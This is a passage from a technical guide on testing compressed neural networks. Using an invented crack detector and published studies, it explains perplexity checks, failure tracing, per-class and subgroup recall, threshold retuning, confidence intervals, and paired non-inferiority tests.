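Here p is the probability that the model gave each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. On Wikipedia text, the 16-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 11.5 and the dead 2-bit build scored 66,391. All five dead builds that Patodiya measured had at least 27 times the perplexity of their 16-bit versions, while the 4-bit builds stayed within about 5% of theirs.

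Any cutoff from 10 to 25 times would have separated those groups, but Patodiya chose that range after seeing the results and doesn't know how many good builds such a cutoff would reject. Perplexity also ranks working models poorly. The calibrated medium 3-bit build had about six times the perplexity of the 16-bit version and still solved 76 tasks. The Kaitchup warns that the opposite can also happen, with perplexity barely changing while the model gets much worse at real tasks.

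Perplexity can miss a broken model if it is calculated on text that the model itself wrote, because it then measures how confident the model is in its own words. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Catching broken open-weight quants before they ship*, calculated it this way in a 50-question test for the small models that they run on their own server. Three working models scored between 1.18 and 1.31. A model that they had broken on purpose scored 1.02, close to the minimum of 1, with no repetition and no empty answers, but it got none of the known-answer questions right. They made that model to be fluent and wrong, so the result shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

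### Tracing a failure to its cause

When a file fails, the developer should first test the original with the same questions. If the original fails too, compression probably isn't the cause. After that, the developer can find the fault by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the model now works, suspect |
|---|---|
| Run the same file on another machine or another version of the software | The runtime or the hardware |
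| Prepare the inputs exactly as for the original | The tokenizer, template or image preparation |
| Rebuild the file from the original weights with the same recipe | The published file |
| Rebuild it with calibration data or more bits | The recipe |

Patodiya blamed a file only if it solved at most 2 of the 15 tasks while its rebuild solved at least 5 and beat it by at least 4. If both failed, the next step was a calibrated build at the same level. The failures of the two Llama builds remain unexplained, because there was no rebuild and another publisher's calibrated files also failed.

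In the third row, it matters that both files are made with the same recipe. The first version of Patodiya's study compared the library's nonworking Qwen and Phi files with another publisher's working ones and concluded that the library's conversions were defective. But the other publisher had used calibration data, so the files differed in both publisher and recipe. The second file may also be a copy of the first under another name. The library's nonworking Phi file was byte-identical to two uploads elsewhere, so a developer who used one of those as a second opinion would have learned nothing.

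The MiniMax files illustrate the runtime row. All the early NaNs involved one tensor stored at 4 or 5 bits. bartowski's *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of MiniMax-M2.7 by MiniMaxAI* advises users of NVIDIA graphics chips to build llama.cpp, the program that runs these files, with a setting that switches to different matrix routines. The same file then works, so the fault is probably in llama.cpp. QuantPasture's *MiniMax M2.7 GGUF* page describes a different fix, in which the publisher withdrew its 4-bit file on 12 April and replaced it three days later with one that stores the tensor at 6 bits. Unsloth also suspects that numbers grew too large inside llama.cpp, but says it doesn't know the exact cause.

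A hardware fault can look like a software fault. In *INT8 Tensor Core corruption on Turing sm_75 cuBLAS llama.cpp BPE tokenizer*, Tsitola saw models with one type of tokenizer print only question marks and blamed the tokenizer. After 32 custom builds of the software and more than 15 hours, the cause turned out to be a faulty memory chip on the graphics card. The same file worked on a second card, so it is worth trying another card early.

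If the fault lies in the weights or the arithmetic, the developer can look for the layer where it begins. The llama.cpp instructions say to convert the original to the new format, verify the conversion against the original's outputs, and only then quantize, which separates conversion mistakes from rounding errors. Small mismatches during verification can be harmless, so the instructions also suggest first checking an earlier model of the same family to see what difference is normal.

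The layer-by-layer comparison runs one input through both models and measures how far each layer's activations have moved:

relative error = sum of (original − compressed)² / sum of original²

A value of 0 means a perfect match, and replacing every activation with zero would give 1. Errors pass from layer to layer, so it helps to measure each layer again with the original's activations as its input. For a broken version of the invented crack detector, the results might be:

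| Layer | Error in a normal run | Error with the original's input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.004 |

Layer 4 has the largest error in a normal run, but that error comes from layer 3. The *Quantize ONNX Models* guide for ONNX Runtime, another program for running networks, recommends leaving the worst tensors unrounded or choosing a different quantization or calibration method. ONNX Runtime includes functions that match up the weights and activations of the original and quantized models. llama.cpp has a similar tool, which logs the tensors at each operation and saves the token IDs with the outputs.

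The comparison is worth repeating on a few dozen inputs. *Quantization Accuracy Debugging*, a guide for the PyTorch toolkit, distinguishes large errors on most inputs, which come from the quantization itself, from large errors on a few unusual inputs. It also lists a third kind, in which the fast routine for a layer doesn't match the reference version. A developer can test for this by running layer 3 in both routines with the same rounded weights. If the reference version gives the right activations, the weights are fine and the runtime needs fixing. If both are wrong, the developer should try calibration data or more bits for that layer. Patodiya recommends withholding a build that still fails after calibration.

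## Measuring recall and precision for each class

A compressed file that passes those quick checks is ready for the full test, which should give counts for each class as well as accuracy. Suppose the test set for the invented crack detector holds 10,000 labelled parts, 100 of them cracked, about what the factory makes in a day. The manufacturer has two candidates, one rounded to 8 bits and one pruned.

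| | Original | 8-bit | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked parts found, of 100 | 90 | 88 | 60 |
| False alarms, among 9,900 sound parts | 50 | 54 | 20 |
| Headline accuracy | 99.40% | 99.34% | 99.40% |
| Recall on cracked parts | 90% | 88% | 60% |
| Precision on cracked parts | 64% | 62% | 75% |

The original and the pruned model each make 60 mistakes, so their accuracy is identical, but 40 of the pruned model's mistakes are missed cracks, compared with 10 of the original's. With 40 missed cracks a day, the buyer would return every delivery. The pruned model flags only the most obvious cracks, which explains both why it misses more and why its precision is higher.

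The 8-bit model has the lowest accuracy of the three, but it is the only compressed model that meets the requirements. With the original at 90% recall, a compressed model needs at least 87% recall and 60% precision, and the 8-bit model reaches 88% and 62%. These margins are narrow and the test included only 100 cracked parts, so the manufacturer needs a confidence interval to know how far to trust the result.

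### Choosing the decision threshold again

Before rejecting the pruned model, the manufacturer should check whether a lower decision threshold would fix the problem without many false alarms. Pruning may have lowered most of the "cracked" scores by a similar amount, leaving many cracked parts below the threshold. In that case cracked parts still rank above sound ones, and a lower threshold would find them again. If pruning has instead mixed cracked and sound parts together in the ranking, a lower threshold would also flag many sound parts.

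To find out which has happened, the manufacturer can:

1. collect labelled photographs that are not in the test set, as a *tuning set*
2. run the pruned model on them and rank them by "cracked" score
3. set the threshold at the highest score that still gives the recall it wants
4. fix that threshold and run the test set once

The tuning set has to be separate from the test set because the threshold that looks best on any one set of photographs does so partly by chance. Choosing it on the test set would tend to inflate the result.

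Suppose the pruned model, with its new threshold, finds 86 cracks and raises 90 false alarms. Its precision is 86 / 176, or 49%. The inspector has time for 140 checks a day, so 36 flagged parts would go unchecked. The original model finds four more cracks with 40 fewer false alarms. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the pruned model has become worse at telling cracked parts from sound ones.

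The *AUC* is a common measure of how well a model ranks items. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, so perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar V (2026) built two detectors that predict from a few seconds of Tamil telephone speech whether the speaker has finished. He rounded both to 8 bits, with activation ranges fixed in advance from 256 calibration clips, and tested them on 4,168 clips.

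| Detector | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 32-bit | 83.35% | 0.904 |
| Small, 8-bit | 79.32% | 0.899 |
| Large, 32-bit | 86.23% | 0.922 |
| Large, 8-bit | 73.46% | 0.792 |

The small detector lost four points of accuracy but kept its ranking of the inputs, so a new threshold should recover most of the loss. The large detector lost both accuracy and its ranking. The fixed activation ranges caused these losses. When the software computed the ranges as the model ran, both 8-bit versions matched their originals to within the variation between training runs.

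A shifted threshold can also make a compressed model look better than its original. Santhoshkumar V tested an existing detector, Smart Turn v3.2, on the same clips. The 8-bit file scored 70.30% and the 32-bit file 59.50%, although their AUCs differed by only 0.008.

Often part of the loss comes from a threshold that no longer suits the compressed network, and part from poorer ranking of the examples. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) describes a network that predicts collisions from dashcam video. After pruning, its balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls on the two classes, fell from 71.2% to 57.5% at a threshold of 0.5. A new threshold, chosen on separate videos, raised it to 67.7%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The AUC had fallen from 0.79 to 0.75, which is consistent with a smaller loss that no threshold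 could undo. Khan and Tiwari likewise advise refitting any probability threshold after deleting layers from the text classifier Laya.

AUC is a poor substitute for precision when the positive class is rare. The pruned crack detector's 90 false alarms are 0.9% of the sound parts, up from 0.5% for the original. That 0.4-point increase barely changes the AUC, but it lowers precision from 64% to 49%. Precision at the recall the task requires is more useful than AUC.

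Santhoshkumar V first chose the threshold that gave the large detector its best accuracy on 2,325 tuning clips. This raised accuracy by 0.29 points on those clips but lowered it by 1.13 on the test set. Accuracy barely changes near its peak, so the best threshold can vary widely between sets of clips. It was 0.24 on the tuning clips and 0.65 on the test clips. Choosing a threshold to meet a target error rate worked better. A threshold that wrongly reported "finished" for at most 10% of unfinished turns on the tuning clips did so for 12% to 14% on the test set. The manufacturer should therefore aim for a recall a few points above what it needs.

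Published false-alarm rates are also hard to interpret without their denominators. In Santhoshkumar V's data, the same errors make up 10.1% of all clips but 27.4% of the clips in which the speaker had not finished. The original crack detector's 50 false alarms are 0.5% of uncracked parts but 36% of the parts it flags, and the inspector's workload depends on the second figure.

### Thirty trainings for each setting

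Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019, revised 2021) gave the first systematic evidence that compression affects some classes more than others, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* A network's starting weights and the order of its training data are random, so training the same design twice gives somewhat different recall on each class. To separate that noise from the effect of compression, they trained 30 models for each setting. Their largest experiment used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

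For each class and each model *k*, they computed how far the class stood from the model's overall accuracy:

d(k) = recall of model k on the class − overall accuracy of model k

This gives 30 values for the uncompressed models and 30 for the compressed ones. Welch's t-test then compares the two averages, allowing for how much the values vary:

t = (mean d, compressed − mean d, uncompressed) / √(variance, compressed / 30 + variance, uncompressed / 30)

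A class counted as affected if a difference that large would arise by chance no more than 5% of the time. Because the formula subtracts overall accuracy, a class that falls exactly as much as the average doesn't count as affected, but one that improves or falls less than the average can.

At that 5% level, 1,000 tests produce about 50 positives even when compression has done nothing. Some of the classes in each count are therefore false positives, and a rough correction is possible. If *r* classes really changed and the test caught them all, the count would be

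count = r + 0.05 × (1,000 − r), so r = (count − 50) / 0.95

The last column applies this formula to the published counts.

| Model | Accuracy | Classes counted as affected | Estimated real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | | |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 8 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 73 |
| 8-bit, ranges set as the model runs | 76.10% | 144 | 99 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 19 |
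| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 126 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 339 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 618 |

The count of 58 for 16-bit models is about what chance alone would give. If the tests were independent, the count for an unchanged model would typically vary by about 7 either side of 50. The 637 for 90% pruning is far beyond chance. These estimates may be too low, because the test is likely to miss some small changes. A developer who needs to know which classes changed can use the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each class. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.005% for 1,000 classes.

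The amount of compression seems to matter at least as much as the method for how individual classes are affected. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization harms individual classes less than pruning does. It did less harm than 90% pruning, but the 90% pruned models had also lost four points of accuracy. The fixed-point 8-bit models had the same accuracy as the 30% pruned models but more affected classes.

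Among the affected classes, the average drop in recall was larger than the average gain. So a small change in accuracy can be the net result of a few large losses and many small gains.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, applied the same kind of test to distillation, with five trainings per setting. They compared a small ImageNet network trained by distillation with the same network trained only on labels. At temperature 2, 77 classes differed, not far above the 50 expected by chance, and at temperature 5, 190 differed. The number of classes on which the distilled network differed from its large teacher fell from 314 to 218. Higher temperatures seem to make the student's strengths and weaknesses across classes more like the teacher's. They note that such a change isn't necessarily harmful, and a developer has to look at which classes changed and in which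 direction.

### The images behind the lost recall

Hooker and colleagues also compared predictions on individual images. For each image, they took the most common prediction among the 30 uncompressed models and the most common among the 30 pruned ones. At 90% pruning, the two differed on 10.27% of the ImageNet test images. The uncompressed models got only 39.81% of those images right, against 76.75% of all test images.

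They then asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images, without saying which ones the models had disagreed about.

| What people saw | Images with differing answers | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or image too unclear to support it | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Object easily confused with a similar class | 43.55% | 8.9% |

So some of the recall lost to pruning was on images with doubtful labels. When a compressed model loses recall on a class, it is worth having someone check the images it missed before calling the loss serious. In the factory, an inspector could look again at the 40 parts labeled cracked that the pruned model missed, and may find that a few are only scratched.

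The image counts also contain noise. The most common answer from the 16-bit models differed from that of the original models on 2,019 images, more than the 1,819 for 30% pruning. That suggests two groups of 30 training runs would disagree on about 2,000 images regardless of compression. The count at 90% pruning, 5,136 images, is well above that. The pruned models also lost more accuracy than the originals on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs.

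### Why some classes lose more than others

A class is vulnerable if many of its items have small score gaps. This tends to happen with hard classes, which resemble others, and with rare classes, which had too few training examples for the network to separate them well.

Good, Lin and colleagues, in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (2022), isolated the first kind by using only datasets in which every class is equally common. They measured how far each class's recall stands from overall accuracy, as a share of that accuracy:

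normalized recall balance = (recall − accuracy) / accuracy

In their example, a model has 80% accuracy, with recall of 90% on class X and 70% on class Y. After pruning, accuracy is 60% and the recalls are 70% and 50%. Both classes have lost 20 points, and each recall is still 10 points from the accuracy. But the balance for class Y has gone from −10/80 to −10/60, a third larger in magnitude. With only two classes, 50% recall on Y is also no better than guessing.

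They summarized each model by fitting a straight line to the balance of every class after pruning, plotted against its balance before. A slope above 1 means that pruning widened the differences between classes, and a slope below 1 means that it narrowed them. They trained 30 networks of 56 layers on CIFAR-10, pruned the smallest weights and then trained each network a little more.

| Weights kept | Accuracy | Slope |
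|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89.7% | 0.93 |
| 1 in 4 | 89.3% | 0.95 |
| 1 in 10 | 88.1% | 1.06 |
| 1 in 20 | 85.8% | 1.24 |
| 1 in 50 | 78.7% | 1.79 |

Mild pruning made the classes slightly more equal, and heavy pruning made the weak classes weaker. The measure divides by accuracy, so it grows as accuracy falls, but this explains only part of the increase. Between the first row and the last, the fall in accuracy alone would multiply the slope by 1.14, and the slope nearly doubled. At heavy pruning, the effect was larger on harder datasets and in smaller networks. The crack detector's recall on cracked parts is well below its overall accuracy, so heavy pruning would be expected to hurt that class. The experiments covered only balanced data, though, and a class that makes up 1% of the parts may suffer more.

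The cause can also be a particular fault in how the model was compressed. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) took a network that sorts internet traffic on small devices into 34 classes, 33 of them attacks, trained it five times, and pruned 80% of the weights in every layer. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%, and 17 classes were damaged, meaning that their recall fell by at least 10 points and by more than twice its normal variation between trainings, in at least three of the five networks. In one network, recall on one type of attack fell from 68% to zero.

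The damage came from pruning the first layer, which has only 192 weights. Pruning left 38 of them, and 29 of the layer's 64 filters lost every connection to the input. When Biswas left those 192 weights alone and pruned the rest as before, only two classes were damaged. A different type of network pruned to fewer remaining weights had no damaged classes, so the number of weights removed does not explain the damage. Storing the final layer in 8 bits also did no harm. A developer should check whether a different way of compressing the network avoids a loss on some classes before accepting it.

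Biswas's five pruned networks also differed greatly from one another. *F1* combines a class's precision and recall, and the average F1 over the 34 classes ranged from 0.405 in the best network to 0.009 in the worst. Studies that average many trainings show what a compression method tends to do, but a developer releasing one network needs the class counts for that network.

### Macro averages and the worst class

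With two classes a developer can read every figure, but with 100 or 1,000 some summary is necessary. A *macro average* computes a measure for each class and then averages the classes with equal weight, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Macro recall is the average of the class recalls, which for two classes is the balanced accuracy of the dashcam example. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores:

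F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The crack detector's models compare as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.40% | 94.7% | 0.873 |
| 8-bit | 99.34% | 93.7% | 0.862 |
| Pruned | 99.40% | 79.9% | 0.832 |
| Pruned, new threshold | 98.96% | 92.5% | 0.809 |

Macro recall clearly shows the first pruned model's failure. It penalizes the model with the new threshold much less, because 40 extra false alarms among 9,900 sound parts hardly change the recall on sound parts. Macro-F1 includes precision and ranks that model last.

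Macro averages can still hide losses on some classes, since gains on others can cancel them. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) trained a network to recognize 120 plant conditions, replaced it with a smaller one and then rounded that to 8 bits. From the first network to the final file, accuracy fell from 98.51% to 98.46% and macro-F1 from 96.87% to 96.23%. Nearly all of the fall in macro-F1 came from the switch to the smaller network. Average recall on the fruit classes fell by 6.97 points. They chose that group after seeing the results and describe the finding as exploratory, so it is a reason to test fruit again with more images.

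The lowest recall of any class is unreliable when classes are small, though it is a natural figure to report alongside the average. Fifteen of the plant classes had fewer than 20 test images, and in a class with four images a single error changes recall by 25 percentage points. With hundreds of classes, chance partly determines which one has the lowest recall. It is better to name the classes that matter before testing, collect enough examples of each, and set a limit for each, as the manufacturer did for cracked parts.

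Merging classes can also hide a loss. When Biswas merged all attack types into one class, his pruned detectors had a slightly higher F1 for attacks than the originals, 0.972 against 0.969. But the share of harmless traffic they flagged as attacks rose from 32.1% to 82.1%, and balanced accuracy on the same two classes fell from 81.8% to 58.5%. The F1 barely reflected the extra false alarms because most of the test traffic consisted of attacks.

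Compression doesn't always favour some classes over others. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) describes a four-class system that kept almost the same counts in every class after quantization-aware training at 8 bits, and its precision at each level of recall stayed the same. With post-training quantization, the outcome depended on the activation ranges, and one version without hand-set ranges fell from 94% accuracy to 75%. In *Deep Learning-Driven Peptide Classification in Biological Nanopores* (2025), ordinary and macro accuracy fell together as the researchers pruned their networks, and they concluded that the loss did not depend on class. This is weaker evidence because both figures are averages, and on a test set with equal numbers in each class they are identical even if some classes lose more accuracy than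 others.

### Subgroups within a class

Recall for a whole class is also an average. Suppose that 20 of the 100 cracked parts in the invented test have hairline cracks. The original model finds 14 of those and 76 of the 80 parts with larger cracks. The 8-bit model finds 10 with hairline cracks and 78 with larger ones. Its total of 88 meets the manufacturer's limit, but recall on hairline cracks has fallen from 70% to 50%. If parts with hairline cracks are the ones that break in use, the manufacturer needs a separate limit for them and more than 20 test examples.

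Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, measured this in networks that detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. They reported relative increases in error rates, which convert to the following figures.

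| | Original | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on blond hair, everyone | 78.0% | 70.4% |
| Recall on blond hair, women | 80.9% | 73.2% |
| Recall on blond hair, men | 37.4% | 32.1% |
| Wrongly reported as blond, women | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Wrongly reported as blond, men | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Their main evidence that pruning harms the rarer group is that false reports rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. But the rise for men is half a percentage point, and recall fell further for women than for men. The network already missed most blond men before pruning. Relative and absolute changes can differ on which group was harmed more, so a report should give both, along with the original network's figure.

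The damage to one group was clearer in a speech-recognition system. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from OpenAI's Whisper, which processes the sound, and retrained the component that connects it to a language model. They measured word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

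| Speakers | Original | 2 layers removed | 8 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 31.7% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| All groups | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |

Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate but raised it for Black speakers, who already had the highest rate and were the only group whose errors rose significantly. With six layers removed, the overall rate was 32.0%, within the 40% limit that Kolluri and colleagues considered usable, but the rate for Black speakers was 42.8%. The researchers propose making the worst group's error rate an explicit criterion for release.

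Each version was trained only once, so some of the small change from removing two layers could be random variation between training runs. The hidden loss appeared only with the largest Whisper model. With the two smaller ones, removing two layers raised the overall error rate by 2.3 and 10.8 points, which is easy to notice. In tests on another collection of recordings, the differences between accents did not clearly grow.

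Results on medical images are similarly mixed. In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) rounded several networks that diagnose skin conditions. At 8 bits, average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group stayed within one percentage point of the original in every network. At 4 bits, one network tested on groups defined by sex kept its average accuracy, at 81.4% against the original's 81.3%, while accuracy for its worst-served group fell from 81.0% to 79.1%. Most of the other 4-bit networks got much worse for every group, so average accuracy was enough to detect the problem.

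Those results also show why it is a poor choice to set a limit on the gap between groups. In one network tested on groups defined by skin type, 4-bit rounding shrank the gap from 12.6 points to 1.9 by cutting average accuracy from 56.3% to 3.0%. A limit on the worst group's accuracy would have rejected that model, which a limit on the gap alone would have passed.

Subgroup figures require labels that many test sets lack. Photographs of cracked parts may be labelled only "cracked", with no record of the type of crack, the lighting or the finish of the metal. Labelling them all is expensive, but the manufacturer can start with the cracks that the original model found and the compressed model missed. If most of those are hairline cracks, or are on parts with a dark finish, the manufacturer can label and test that subgroup next.

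## Deciding whether a measured loss is real and tolerable

The 8-bit crack detector found 88 of the 100 cracked parts in its test, and the manufacturer requires at least 85%. Another 100 cracked parts from the same line would probably give a different count, perhaps 84 or 91. So the manufacturer can't yet tell whether the model would find at least 85% of cracked parts over months of production.

### How far to trust 88 out of 100

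A *confidence interval* is the range of true values that fit a test result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which works well for proportions and modest samples, contains every true recall *r* that satisfies

|0.88 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / 100)

The square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the true recall and the share found in a sample of 100. In about 95 of 100 such tests, the observed share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true recall. Solving for *r* gives a range from 80.2% to 93.0%. A model at the bottom of that range would miss about 20 cracks a day, and the buyer sends back any delivery with more than 15. We therefore can't conclude from this test whether the model meets the limit.

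To show that the model passes, the manufacturer needs the lower end of the interval to lie above 85%. Only a recall that is too low matters, so the manufacturer can use a one-sided test, which means checking the lower end of a 90% interval. This test wrongly passes a model with a recall of exactly 85% no more than 5% of the time. With 100 cracked parts, a model has to find 91 to pass, and a model with a true recall of 88% does that only 23% of the time.

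The number of cracked parts that raises this chance to 80% is

n = [1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.88 × 0.12)]² / (0.88 − 0.85)² ≈ 820

The first term sets how far above 85% the measured recall must be to pass. The second adds enough margin for a model with 88% recall to pass four times out of five. With 820 cracked parts, the model passes if it finds at least 714. If the manufacturer instead requires the lower end of a 95% interval to be above 85%, it needs about 1,050 cracked parts.

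The answer depends heavily on how far the model's true recall is above the limit.

| True recall | Cracked parts needed | Randomly drawn parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 280 | 28,000 |
| 88% | 820 | 82,000 |
| 87% | 1,890 | 189,000 |
| 86% | 7,730 | 773,000 |

The numbers in the last column are so large because only 1% of parts are cracked. At three minutes each, checking 82,000 parts by hand would take an inspector 4,100 hours. Finding a build with 90% recall could easily take less work than proving that one with 86% is good enough.

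### Collecting cracked parts on purpose

The manufacturer can gather cracked parts wherever they turn up, rather than sampling the whole line at random, because recall depends only on cracked parts. The parts do have to resemble the ones the model will meet. Parts that the original model flagged are a bad source, because the original's recall on them is 100% by construction and a close copy will look almost as good. Parts returned by the buyer understate the original's recall, since they are mostly cracks it missed. Collecting more parts from either source doesn't remove the bias. The safest source is cracks that inspectors found without help from either model.

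Precision needs a correction, because a test set with extra cracked parts makes false alarms look rarer among the flagged parts than they are. If the test has 820 cracked parts and 9,900 sound ones, and the model finds 722 cracks and raises 54 false alarms, 93% of the flagged parts are cracked. On the line the figure is much lower:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of parts on the line that are cracked, R is recall, and F is the share of sound parts that the model flags as cracked. With π = 1%, R = 88% and F = 54 / 9,900, precision is 62%.

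F is uncertain too. The Wilson interval for 54 false alarms in 9,900 runs from about 41 to 70, which puts precision between 56% and 68% even if recall is exactly 88%. Checking the 60% precision limit therefore also requires testing more parts, in this case sound ones, which are easier to find. They should be a random sample of the line's sound parts, because hand-picking clean ones would make F look too low.

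### Two builds with the same two-point loss

The manufacturer also requires that the compressed model's recall be no more than 3 points below the original's. Because this compares two models, both should classify the same photographs. If the set happens to contain many difficult cracks, recall will fall for both models, but the difference between them will change less than either model's recall does.

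The 8-bit build seemed to miss hairline cracks more often, so suppose the manufacturer collects 1,000 parts with hairline cracks and applies the 3-point tolerance to them. The original finds 700, and two new builds, A and B, each find 680. A *drop* is a part that only the original gets right, and a *gain* is a part that only the compressed model gets right.

| | Build A | Build B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both models | 675 | 580 |
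| Drops | 25 | 120 |
| Gains | 5 | 100 |
| Found by neither | 295 | 200 |

Build A behaves like a lightly rounded copy of the original network, while Build B might be a small network trained by distillation, with its own strengths and weaknesses.

McNemar's test, from 1947, checks whether the difference could be due to chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for compressed language models. The test uses only the drops and gains, because an item that both models get right or both get wrong is no evidence about which is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, equally likely to be a drop or a gain. For build A, 25 of the 30 disagreements are drops. The probability of a split at least that uneven in either direction, if the models were equally good, is called the *p-value*, and here it is 0.0003.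 For build B, 120 of the 220 disagreements are drops, which gives a p-value of 0.20, well above the usual 5% cutoff. The paper counts only splits in the harmful direction, which halves both p-values but doesn't change either conclusion.

So the loss in build A is real, and the loss in build B may be luck. That doesn't settle which build is acceptable. The manufacturer needs to know how large each loss could be, which is the question a *non-inferiority test* answers:

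loss = (drops − gains) / n

standard error = √(drops + gains − (drops − gains)² / n) / n

A build passes if the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below the tolerated loss. That sum is the upper end of a 90% interval, which is enough because the test only has to rule out a loss that is too large.

| | Build A | Build B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error | 0.54 points | 1.48 points |
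| 90% interval for the loss | 1.1 to 2.9 | −0.4 to 4.4 |
| McNemar p-value | 0.0003 | 0.20 |
| Shown to be within 3 points? | Yes | No |

A manufacturer that accepted any build without a statistically significant loss would reject A, whose loss is almost certainly under 3 points, and accept B, whose loss could be 4.4 points. Tests often fail to find a difference only because they are small or noisy.

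Build A only just passes. It would fail with a 95% interval, which would end at 3.07 points, so the manufacturer has to choose the confidence level and the tolerance before testing. If A's true loss is exactly 2 points, it would pass a second test of the same size only about 58% of the time.

If the manufacturer had tested the original and build A on separate sets of 1,000 parts instead of pairing their results on the same parts, the standard error would have been 2.07 points, nearly four times as large. In one of Kübler and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points over 25,282 benchmark questions when the software kept part of the model's working memory in 8 bits. The paired standard error was 0.19 points and the p-value 0.00002, so the loss was real. The 90% interval ends at about 1.1 points, so a developer with a 2-point tolerance could accept the loss.

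### Planning the paired test

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of items a paired test needs:

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m]²

Here *d* is the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right, and *m* is the tolerated loss. The formula assumes that compression has truly cost nothing. If the true loss is δ, then m − δ replaces m, and the number rises steeply. For a 3-point tolerance:

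| | True loss of 0 | True loss of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree on 3% of items, like build A | 210 | 1,850 |
| Models disagree on 22%, like build B | 1,500 | 13,600 |

These figures give an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test like the manufacturer's. Singh applies the same formula to equivalence, which also requires ruling out a *gain* larger than m, but two truly identical models would then pass only about 60% of the time. Raising the 0.842 to 1.282 brings the chance back to 80%.

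The disagreement rate has to be measured in a trial run, because a benchmark's difficulty doesn't predict it well. Singh finds that the typical rate for compressed models is 14% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions, so MMLU needs nearly three times as many items.

Most published comparisons can't establish whether a loss is real or whether it is tolerable. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of a quantized language model with its original on a single task. In 71% of them, the data neither revealed a significant difference nor showed that the models were within 2 points of each other. Singh's counts imply that 11 comparisons showed both a significant difference and that the models were within 2 points, as build A does. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none used a tolerance set beforehand.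 Of the 11 claims with enough information to check, ten had enough test items for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, so the usual weakness was the missing tolerance.

### When every service scores 98% or 99%

Suppose a developer compares several online services that run the same language model at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each service attempts the same 240 tasks and solves between 236 and 238 of them (98.3% to 99.2%).

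These results are not enough to conclude that 4 bits are as good as 16. The Wilson interval is 95.8% to 99.3% for 236 passed tasks and 97.0% to 99.8% for 238. The totals only allow the two services to be treated as separate samples, which gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from a 1.5-point advantage for the lower-scoring service to a 3.4-point disadvantage. A 3.4-point disadvantage would mean about five times as many failed tasks as the better service had.

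Task-by-task results would narrow that interval but could not produce a significant difference, because McNemar's test at the 5% level needs at least six drops, even with no gains, and no service failed more than four tasks. The model can solve nearly all of these tasks easily, so moderate damage would rarely turn a success into a failure, which is known as a *ceiling effect*. Easy tasks like these can expose a dead file but are unsuitable for measuring small losses.

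Harder tasks leave more room for differences to appear. Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (2026) found that a 4-bit version of that model matched the full one on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step computer work, while a 1-bit version did about as well as guessing on GPQA Diamond. Services running the same model can also differ widely. OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to many such services, tests the ones that run DeepSeek V4 Flash. Moustafa's *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (2026) reports that on 7 September DeepSeek's own service scored 90% on GPQA Diamond and 81% on a test of using external tools, while DigitalOcean's scored 75% and 58% with the same weights. The services also run different software, so compression may not be the reason, but a test on which they all scored 98% would probably have hidden much of the gap.

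A pass count also doesn't measure the cost of each answer. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* (collectgarbage) reports that more heavily quantized services for the model GLM 5.2 used 6% more tokens per problem.

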